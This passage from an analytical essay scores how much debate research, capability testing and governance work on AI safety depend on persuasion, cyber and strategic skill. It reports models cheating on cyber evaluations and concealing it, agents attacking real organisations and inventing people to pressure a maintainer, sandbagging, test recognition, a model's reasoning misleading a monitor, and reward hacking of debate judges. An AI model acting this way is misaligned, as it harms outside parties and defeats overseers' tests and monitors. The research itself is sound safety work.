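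He also considers manipulation urgent, because the AIs that help with alignment research will be in a position to manipulate researchers. A reduced assistant is less dangerous in this respect but, as with formal specifications, could do little to help define manipulation.

### AI as a partner in the work

In 2024 Demski found language models useful for programming but got "just garbage" when he tried to discuss his own research with them. He had mostly used versions of Claude before Claude 3. The difference puzzled him, because both tasks turn informal descriptions into formal ones. He suspected that models had seen much less mathematical philosophy than code in training, but didn't think this was the whole explanation. The models also agreed with whatever he said and repeated it back to him, and when they reasoned at length they were usually wrong. He suggested connecting them to theorem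 provers.

Two years later, the technical help had improved more than the conceptual help. In a discussion that began in March 2026, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reported that he and a colleague tried to hand work to models about once a day. He found them good at finding known facts and sometimes able to combine a few into a dense but conceptually simple proof, but "almost always useless" for anything new. After Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, a participant who was still testing them said they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but left open whether they could help with new theory. The mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) wrote in August that this was the year models became a net help to his understanding of mathematics, though still a small one.

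These are a few people's impressions, and they seem to conflict with AI's results on open problems, such as the Navier–Stokes result and the hundreds of manuscripts that followed. *Turing Agent* (2026) cites OpenAI's May 2026 announcement that a model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia, an agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think that has produced entire mathematical papers. The disproof is the most relevant of these results, because disproving a conjecture is much like showing that a proposed definition fails. But none of them shows that a model can decide which definition is worth having, since an open problem comes with its concepts already defined, and in Aletheia's case a researcher poses the problem.

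The project by Duclaux and colleagues is better evidence because it belongs to this agenda. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to be proved. AI agents built on Claude Opus and Fable then wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of machine-checked proof in about two months. The project settled several open problems and refuted an example in an earlier paper. An assistant that could only do the agents' part of the work would be a great help to a theorist who already had a concept like FairBot, but not to one still looking for such a concept.

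Carlsmith expects AIs to become capable of philosophy as they improve in general, but he thinks getting them to do it the way people want will be harder. Demski's complaint about models that agree with everything suggests that disposition was already part of the problem. If so, better training could let assistants do more of the conceptual work, and losing strategic skill would then matter more than it does now, while people do most of that work.

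More inventive assistants would also make it harder to tell good concepts from bad ones. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work, since the powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet. An anonymous critic replied that for every mathematical model that captures a real system, there are vast numbers of similar ones that don't, and that theorists could test their ideas on people and current AI models. Another commenter, aysja, cited relativity, information theory and Turing machines as concepts that came from pure thought. The critic answered that such theories succeeded only because scientists then checked them against experiments.

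A proof cannot show that a definition fits the world. Until experiments can test the fit, theorists have to judge new concepts by argument, and a persuasive AI assistant could win support for a poor concept.

### Scores

| Skill | Score | Stage that sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1 | Doing the work |
| Cyber | 0 | None |
| Strategic, narrow definition | 2 | Checking |
| Strategic, broad definition | 3 | Choosing the question, doing the work and checking |

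Persuasion scores 1 because defining manipulation, and therefore corrigibility, takes knowledge of how people influence each other, though most of the theory doesn't. New concepts also need advocates, but theorists can argue for their own ideas. Cyber skill scores 0 because even work on agents that tamper with their own hardware treats the tampering abstractly.

The narrow strategic score is 2 because researchers test a definition by looking for an agent that could exploit it, and the agenda has few experiments that could reveal flaws in other ways. A reader who regards the program that beats JustBot as an ordinary counterexample would give a 1.

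The score rises to 3 on the broad definition. Theorists have to decide which puzzle to pursue, how long to stay with a definition that isn't working, and which results will matter years later, usually without a benchmark to measure their progress.

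## Debate and other methods that rely on human judges

Debate is a method of supervision in which two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. The debaters therefore have to be persuasive, but it is less clear that an assistant helping with research on debate has to be.

### How debate is supposed to work

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for high ratings. When people can't tell whether an answer is right, the model can earn a high rating with a convincing mistake. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy.

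Suppose a judge can't read all of a 10,000-line program but wants to know whether it ever sends passwords to an outside server. One debater says it does and points to line 812. The other replies that line 812 runs only during tests. The first then points to line 4,070, which runs line 812 whenever a customer logs in. The judge can now settle the question by checking one line.

Debate is based on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. If so, honest debaters tend to win, and training models to win debates makes them more honest. If judges respond to something other than the truth, training rewards that instead.

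### Persuasive debaters, accurate judges

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this assumption on models that are now old, such as GPT-4-Turbo. The debaters had read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens that the judge had not read. Over three rounds, each debater defended one of two answers to a hard question about the story. A tool marked quotations as genuine if they matched the text exactly. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, which argued for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

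| Judge | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

To make a debater more persuasive, the team generated up to 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model preferred. That model had not read the story either. The team then held a tournament among 20 debaters and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, with one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Let A be the first rating minus the second. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the ratings imply that the judge picks the correct answer with probability

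accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

A 100-point rating advantage gives 64% accuracy, and a 200-point advantage gives 76%. The more persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they were right, so judges became more accurate. Accuracy would have stayed the same if greater persuasiveness had raised both ratings equally. With a single adviser, selecting for persuasive arguments helped most when the adviser was wrong, and judges became less accurate.

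The quotation tool was important to these results because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could otherwise have invented a different story and the judge could not have found out. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the correct side argued weakly, often by choosing a poor quotation. The persuasiveness ratings probably measured, in part, skill at finding the right evidence.

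### Judges who respond to style

Later results are more mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between overseer and AI. In all four games, success became less likely as the AI grew stronger. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when debaters can't quote from text hidden from the judge, holding a debate has not consistently beaten having the judge answer without one.

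In their own experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (guessing would score 50%), while talking to a single adviser did not help. Results for AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small Google model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

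In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether style can sway judges more than substance. They wrote 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, they kept the facts of the story the same but rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or to keep returning to a point made early on. Among 369 judges, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

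The team kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. Speaking order mattered even more than the rewrites did. Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

Training can push a debater towards whatever sways the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. Without debate, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the same model also acted as a critic, which received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key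 replaced the judge.

This worked only after the team limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this, though it also kept the critic from explaining some objections fully. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably teach models to exploit the judge.

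### What the assistant has to do

The debaters in these studies are subject models, so their skill does not count towards the agenda's dependence on persuasion. An assistant could do its part of the research without persuading anyone. It would choose questions with known answers, write the debaters' instructions, build tools such as the quotation checker, run the training and analyse the verdicts. It might also try to prove that an honest debater can win under certain rules.

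Even making a debater more persuasive doesn't require a persuasive assistant. Khan and colleagues did it by generating many arguments and keeping the one a model preferred. Liu and colleagues gave a language model a definition and examples of each manipulative style and tested the results on six AI judges. A reduced assistant could use either method if it still knew enough about persuasion, which would also let it build the removed skill into another model.

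An assistant that knows little about how people judge would have more trouble predicting how debaters might mislead a judge. With an AI judge, researchers can run the training and see what goes wrong, as Kenton and colleagues did. Human judges are much slower; Khan and colleagues needed four weeks to collect 953 judgements for their final test. Researchers who plan to train models on human verdicts therefore have to rule out most tricks in advance, and the assistant would think of fewer of them.

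It would also be less able to warn judges about manipulation, which they often miss. Only 30% of the judges in the detective study could say which side had used a manipulative style. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% of the others), though this may be because they were more careful readers.

The agenda would depend much more on persuasion skill if the assistant were a debater. For example, a laboratory might check the assistant's research by having one copy defend a result and another attack it. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that judges would reach less accurate verdicts if the copies were less persuasive, at least if removing persuasion skill also made them worse at finding and presenting evidence.

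### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant would rather begin with a system that has no model of its judges. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, they imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Engineers first try it on invented cities, and it produces reasonable-looking designs with supporting figures and arguments. Whether the engineers should trust it with the real city depends, they argue, on whether it models people:

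1. The engineers cannot measure directly whether a design gives people what they want. They can only judge whether it looks good.
2. Some bad designs look good, and they may be easier to produce than good ones.
3. An AI that models the engineers' judgement can fit its designs to that judgement, so it may produce bad designs that look good.
4. An AI without such a model cannot aim at looking good, so when its designs look good, the likelier reason is that they are good.
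5. The engineers' approval is therefore better evidence of a good design if the AI does not model people.

Suppose half of each AI's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 20% of the bad designs from the AI that doesn't model people, an approved design is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If the AI that models people gets 80% of its bad designs approved, the probability is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. Approval is then almost no evidence that a design is good, since half of the designs were good to begin with.

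Even if an AI has no human models, engineers who keep rejecting its designs and adjusting it until they approve may end up selecting an AI that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker than the pressure from an AI that models its judges.

The single-adviser results fit their argument, because approval became less informative when Khan and colleagues selected advice for its appeal. Debate keeps the human model but adds an opponent who benefits from showing the judge where an argument only looks good. The experiments suggest this helps but does not fully restore the independence of the judge's verdict.

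Kumar and Garrabrant's doubts about usefulness also apply to the transit system. People will ride it, so even the task is hard to describe without describing them. Nobody knows how to turn vague wishes into exact specifications without modelling the people who have them, and for some tasks a model of people may give the best results.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on the debate-training study at Google DeepMind, pressed this objection in his reply. An AI could do a vast number of things, and each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities. Twenty yes-or-no facts about residents' wishes could reduce about a million transit designs to one, while an AI that lacked five of those facts would still have 32 to choose from. Shah expected the most useful AI to be the one that gathered and correctly interpreted the most such information. That AI would understand people very well,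 so avoiding human models would greatly reduce performance. He thought developers could accept this loss only with strong global coordination or if one of them was far ahead of the rest.

Shah's objection is stronger against a finished AI product than against a research assistant, whose users can supply many of the missing facts. A reduced assistant that still knew much of what people want would also avoid part of the drawback Shah describes, but would provide only part of the independence that Kumar and Garrabrant want.

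That partial independence would be useful in every agenda that depends on human judgement. Someone reading a safety specification or a new definition of agency could trust a good first impression more if the assistant were bad at creating good impressions. The assistant would still need to be able to explain its work.

### Persuading and explaining

Research on AI persuasion suggests that persuading and explaining are hard to separate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared those who talked to a persuading model with a control group.

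Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 points when it was told to provide facts and evidence. Two techniques based on psychology, appealing to a person's moral values and encouraging people to reflect on their own experiences, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

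*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When participants could donate from a £1 bonus, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But among people contacted again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

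The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When limited to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups in the study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

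A developer therefore can't remove persuasion skill just by removing flattery and emotional appeals. Much of the skill is finding relevant facts and stating them clearly, which a research assistant also has to do. Word limits reduce the advantage of saying more, but some proofs need more than 50 words, and even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

A good explanation works better for true claims than for false ones. A developer could test an assistant for this by having it argue for both kinds of claim and measuring how far it moves its listeners each time. An assistant that moved them 12 points towards true claims and 12 towards false ones would be persuasive, but its arguments wouldn't help people find the truth. If a modified version moved them 9 points towards true claims and 1 towards false ones, the modification would have removed most of the dangerous skill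 and kept most of the useful one. Nobody appears to have tried removing persuasion skill with this aim.

Listeners in such a test should be unsure of the answer, as researchers often are when they read new work. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when listeners had little confidence in their own view. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when listeners were already confident of the truth.

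### Scores

| Skill | Score | Stage that sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2 | Doing the work |
| Cyber | 0 | None |
| Strategic | 1 | Doing the work |

Persuasion scores 2 because designing rules for human judges requires a good understanding of what misleads them, although running the experiments and proving theorems about debate do not. The score would be 3 if the assistant had to take part in the debates. A reader who expects AI judges to replace people could reasonably give a 1.

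Cyber skill scores 0. A debater might try to attack the computer that records the verdicts, but ordinary security staff can guard against that.

Strategic skill scores 1 on the narrow definition. Foreseeing how a dishonest debater would exploit the rules helps, but researchers can also discover many exploits by training debaters and watching how they win, which theorists of agency usually can't do. The score is 2 on the broad definition because someone has to plan a series of slow and expensive studies with human judges.

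## Threat modelling and tests of dangerous capabilities

A threat model states how an AI system could cause serious harm, which abilities each route to that harm requires, and what evidence would show that a system has them. Tests of dangerous capabilities collect that evidence. Threat modellers have to consider anything that a capable system, or a criminal using one, might try, so their work draws on all three skills a reduced assistant lacks. Their task is broader than that of people who design debates, who have to foresee how a model might mislead a judge under fixed rules.

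### From a threat to a test

UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* contains a short threat model. In 2026 the institute's staff used AI models to look for weaknesses in a copy of their research platform. They assumed an attacker who starts with an ordinary researcher's access and wants to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal login credentials. These assumptions determine where the test starts and what counts as success.

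Most routes to harm have several stages, and a model that can manage each stage separately may still fail at the whole. Because the chances multiply, a model with a 95% success rate at each of 32 independent stages completes the route about 19% of the time. Raising the rate at each stage to 99% brings this to about 72%. Tests of single skills can therefore make a model look much closer to carrying out an attack than it is. This is one reason to build long simulations as well as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string of characters.

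*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because a model that fails might succeed with more time or better tools. A threat model should therefore specify how hard testers must try to get a model to succeed before its failure counts as reassuring.

### Building a simulated attack

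UK AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network. To complete the test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack that starts with exploring the network and ends with controlling all of it. Building and using such a test involves seven tasks, and some need far more security expertise than others.

The first is choosing a scenario. UK AISI chose an attacker who already has access to a company's network. Choosing well requires knowing which attacks do the most damage and which of them AI would make easier. A reduced assistant could summarise published incidents, but a security specialist would have to choose between them. UK AISI adds that government testers can draw on national-security expertise, which an assistant is unlikely to have.

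A reduced assistant can help least with designing the tasks. Designers have to give the machines weaknesses that connect into a route of the right difficulty, then find and close any shortcuts, which takes cyber skill. Even UK AISI had help from a security company, SpecterOps, whose page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute thanking the company for its expertise in designing and building the networks. An assistant also has few designs to copy. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access to open, reproducible networks of several machines as a constraint on testing.

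Researchers time human experts so that they can measure models' results against how long the tasks take people. UK AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, for a separate set of shorter tasks, UK AISI timed experts on more than a third and used expert estimates for the rest. A reduced assistant could organise the sessions and analyse the times, but the participants have to be experts. If every estimate is twice the true time, models look more capable than they are, but the measured growth rate is still correct. If only the estimates for the longest tasks are too high, growth also looks too fast. UK AISI has only six tasks that take eight hours or more, and few timings for them.

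A reduced assistant could write most of the test software, which starts the simulated machines, passes the model's commands to them and records what happens. It could also run the tests, where the main decision is how many tokens each model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual size on the five outside cybersecurity. Larger budgets substantially raised scores in several fields, including cybersecurity, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. A low score may therefore mean only that the model ran out of tokens. Checking for this takes computing power and statistics but no hacking skill.

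A program can do part of the grading by counting how many of the 32 steps a model completed. Somebody also has to check how the model completed them, which takes more expertise.

### What the results show

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A full attack takes 32 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

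Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. A reduced assistant could calculate that three successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. The counts alone are not enough to establish that the newer version is better, though even one success shows that a model can complete the attack.

It is harder to work out what the result means outside the simulation. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes, as the institute later did about Opus 5, that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the test could not show how it would do against a well-defended company. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends adding active defenders,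 but warns that this makes tests much more complex and expensive. The designers would also need more strategic skill, because they would have to decide how the defenders respond.

UK AISI was cautious about interpreting failures too. Mythos Preview could not complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment. The newer version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. An assistant that saw only the first score might have found it reassuring, while security specialists who read the records could see why the model had stopped.

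### Models that cheat on the tests

A high score is misleading if the model got it by breaking the rules. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported attempts to cheat in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations and by every model it had checked. The institute defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others probed the test software or attacked machines that were not targets. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

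UK AISI found these attempts with an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions. People also review the records behind the institute's published results. Asking the models was unreliable because they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

The institute estimated how much its monitor misses by testing it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. This method can't measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that nobody has recognised yet. A reduced assistant in the monitor's role would probably miss more, because these tests permit some attacks and forbid others, and the monitor has to understand an attack to tell whether it is permitted.

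In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept going and tried to get into UK AISI's test infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed because the institute had built that infrastructure securely.

### Tests that reached real organisations

A more serious incident at UK AISI came to light on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found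 no evidence of resulting harm.

UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to approach real people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution. This mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the necessary instructions.

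Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which its models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but Anthropic had accidentally left them connected through a misconfiguration, and no prompt listed the systems they were allowed to attack.

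According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was supposed to attack, so it broke into the website of a real company with the same name. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it determined that the company was not part of the exercise.

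### Would a reduced assistant have noticed?

Detecting some of these faults takes no hacking skill. A short program that tries to contact an outside address before each run could have revealed that Anthropic's supposedly closed tests were open. A reviewer with a checklist could have seen that the prompts didn't specify which systems were in scope. A reduced assistant could do both jobs. The testers had more than enough skill for these checks, so they probably lacked a routine that required them.

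Searching old records also takes some cyber skill, but not at every step. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and they missed the ones that contained the fourth incident. Its next search covered 481 million transcripts. A simple filter flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. This search found all four incidents and no others as serious. A reduced assistant could write the filter, but reviewing the flagged transcripts takes some knowledge of attacks.

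Stating the scope in the prompts might not have been enough to prevent the incidents. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A reduced assistant could also run this experiment if someone else came up with the idea.

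An impossible task is harder to detect, because the surest way to check that a task is possible is to solve it. UK AISI is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. A specialist could store a working solution with each task, and a reduced assistant could replay it before every run. But the replay would not reveal unintended routes.

UK AISI used AI models to search its own platform for weaknesses, and every model found something worth fixing. One with strong cyber skill used less than £150 in tokens to find a chain of five steps that let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The institute's engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to uncover it. UK AISI chose mainly models that were among the best at cyber tasks, so the exercise doesn't show what an assistant with reduced cyber skill would have found. Such an assistant would probably catch simple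 mistakes but miss long chains.

An assistant that can't test whether a weakness is exploitable might also raise more false alarms, and it would leave people to sort through all its reports. When models only read the platform's source code, they reported many problems as serious that turned out to be minor or impossible to exploit. The most experienced engineers had to sort through the reports, so this method took the most human time.

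A reduced assistant would probably not have predicted that an agent would invent people to win an argument about code, and UK AISI's own specialists did not predict it either. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Now that both organisations have published these cases, any assistant can check for them. A reduced assistant would therefore be better at preventing repeats than at predicting new failures, which people with all the skills have also struggled to do.

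### Persuasion and strategic threats

In a persuasion test, the model being tested does the persuading, so the designer needs knowledge of persuasion more than skill at it. UK AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, planned early on to test whether AI systems could persuade or deceive people, and its staff included behavioural and social scientists.

An AI that defrauds lonely people would have to start a friendship, keep it going for weeks and then ask for money without arousing suspicion. A test that measures how far one conversation changes an opinion would miss most of this. Court records and victims' accounts describe such frauds in detail, and an assistant that still understood why the frauds work could turn these sources into test scenarios. UK AISI has developed a framework for testing how AI could assist in three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. Test designers also need a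 harmless substitute for the crime, such as participants' donations from a small bonus in the canvassing experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Missing knowledge would do more damage when testers try to get the subject model's best performance. In the British experiments on political persuasion, a designer who told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, instead of asking for facts and evidence, would have underestimated their persuasiveness by about a fifth. Human specialists can suggest better instructions, and a team with enough volunteers can test many.

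A strategic threat is harder to test because the subject model may work against the test. A model that expects a high score to bring restrictions could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten methods for detecting it. A model may also work out where it is. In another UK AISI study, an agent in a sandbox identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its operators, despite countermeasures. As in an alignment audit, designers have to find the clues that would reveal the test to the model. Published cases are less helpful here than for fraud because the model may have read them.

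Anthropic ran into this problem when it rebuilt parts of the incidents as simulations. In one simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved this way roughly 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The 30% might reflect a willingness to attack real companies or an ability to recognise a test, which would support opposite conclusions about safety. Telling these apart requires a simulation that the model can't recognise.

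A persuasive subject model can also mislead whoever reads the results. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. An assistant that has lost both the ability to persuade and its understanding of persuasion might be easier to mislead in this way.

### How much of the work is ordinary research

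A testing team spends much of its time on programming, statistics and reading, which a reduced assistant can do. If these make up most of the work, a high dependence score exaggerates the problem. The table gives rough estimates of how staff might divide their time on a test like The Last Ones.

| Task | Open to a reduced assistant? | Share of staff time | Share the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
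| Choose the scenario | Partly | 5% | 2% |
| Design the tasks | Mostly not | 25% | 5% |
| Time human experts | Partly | 10% | 4% |
| Write the test software | Yes, except for security | 25% | 23% |
| Run the subject model | Yes | 10% | 9% |
| Grade the runs and read the records | Partly | 15% | 10% |
| Draw the conclusion | Partly | 10% | 7% |
| Total | | 100% | 60% |

On these estimates, people keep 40% of the work. If the assistant does its share ten times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. With a full assistant that could do 80% of the work, the speed-up would be about 3.6. An assistant like Opus 5, which is weaker than Mythos 5 mainly at writing exploits, would fall in between.

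The case for the reduced assistant is stronger because tests can be reused. Specialists design a network once, and the team can then run it on each new model, which is mostly work the assistant can do. But tests become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's set of shorter tests on every attempt, and the institute expects networks without defences to become too easy to distinguish the best models. Specialists therefore have to keep designing harder tests, and they do a larger share of the work when models improve faster.

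The value of the 60% also depends on the rest. If a test's scenario is unrealistic or its tasks contain an unnoticed shortcut, a correct program and careful statistics won't make it valid.

### Scores

| Skill | Score | Stage that sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 2 | Doing the work |
| Cyber | 3 | Choosing the question, doing the work and checking |
| Strategic, narrow definition | 2 | Choosing the question |
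| Strategic, broad definition | 3 | Choosing the question, doing the work and checking |

Persuasion scores 2 because people who design tests of manipulation and fraud must understand these well enough to build realistic scenarios and draw out a model's full ability, but most tests of other dangers don't require this knowledge.

Cyber skill scores 3 because specialists have to choose the attack, build the network and recognise cheating in the records. Teams that test for other dangers also need secure machines to run their models on. A reader who gives more weight to how much of the work is ordinary programming could reasonably score it 2.

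Strategic skill scores 2 on the narrow definition because threat modelling means predicting what an opponent will do. If the models being tested regularly try to defeat their tests, checking will need strategic skill too, and the score should rise to 3. The score is already 3 on the broad definition, because a testing team has to decide years ahead which dangers to prepare for and keep replacing tests that have become too easy.

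## Governance research

Like threat modellers, governance researchers have to anticipate opponents, but theirs are companies and governments, which nobody can test in a sandbox.

### What the agenda covers

Governance research includes work on rules for developers, such as which tests a company must run before it releases a model, and on agreements between states and ways to verify that the parties keep them. Researchers also forecast events and study how firms and states will respond to a policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists about 400 open questions, both technical and institutional. The team expects to make progress on only a small subset.

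The American export controls of October 2022 show why responses matter. The rule barred sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that chipmakers then lobbied for different thresholds, chip factories and allied governments reorganised their supply, and China answered with controls of its own. An analyst who read only the rule's text would have missed most of these responses.

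Finding out which policy would work is different from winning support for it, although people often attempt both in one document. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a worldwide cap on the computing used to train an AI system and cites polls in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development. The polls suggest that voters might accept a cap, but they aren't evidence that it would prevent a disaster or that anyone could enforce it.

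### A limit on training between two rivals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (individual calculations by a chip), the same cap as Miotti's. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.

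An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Inspectors looking for a run of 10²⁴ operations would therefore have to find about 10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds of computing, or 29,000 chip-days. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate the size of the smallest facility that can be recognised by satellite, mainly from its cooling equipment.

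| H100s in the facility | Time to reach the limit | Could satellites recognise it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | Mostly, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Rarely, because hospitals and hotels have similar cooling |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | No, it fits in a 12-metre container |

A facility too small for satellites to detect could thus break the limit in a month. Inspectors have to track the chips instead, which is feasible because very few companies make the essential parts. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. About a thousand of those could be enough for the one-month run.

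The draft bans holding more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the limit. But Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, about 110 chips could do in a month what had taken 1,000. The researchers therefore propose restricting some research on algorithms too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions.

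Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several methods. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both states trust. They could also divide chips into pods of, say, 128 and restrict the connections between pods, so the chips can still produce text but can't efficiently train one large model together. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 300,000 chip-days in a month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99%.

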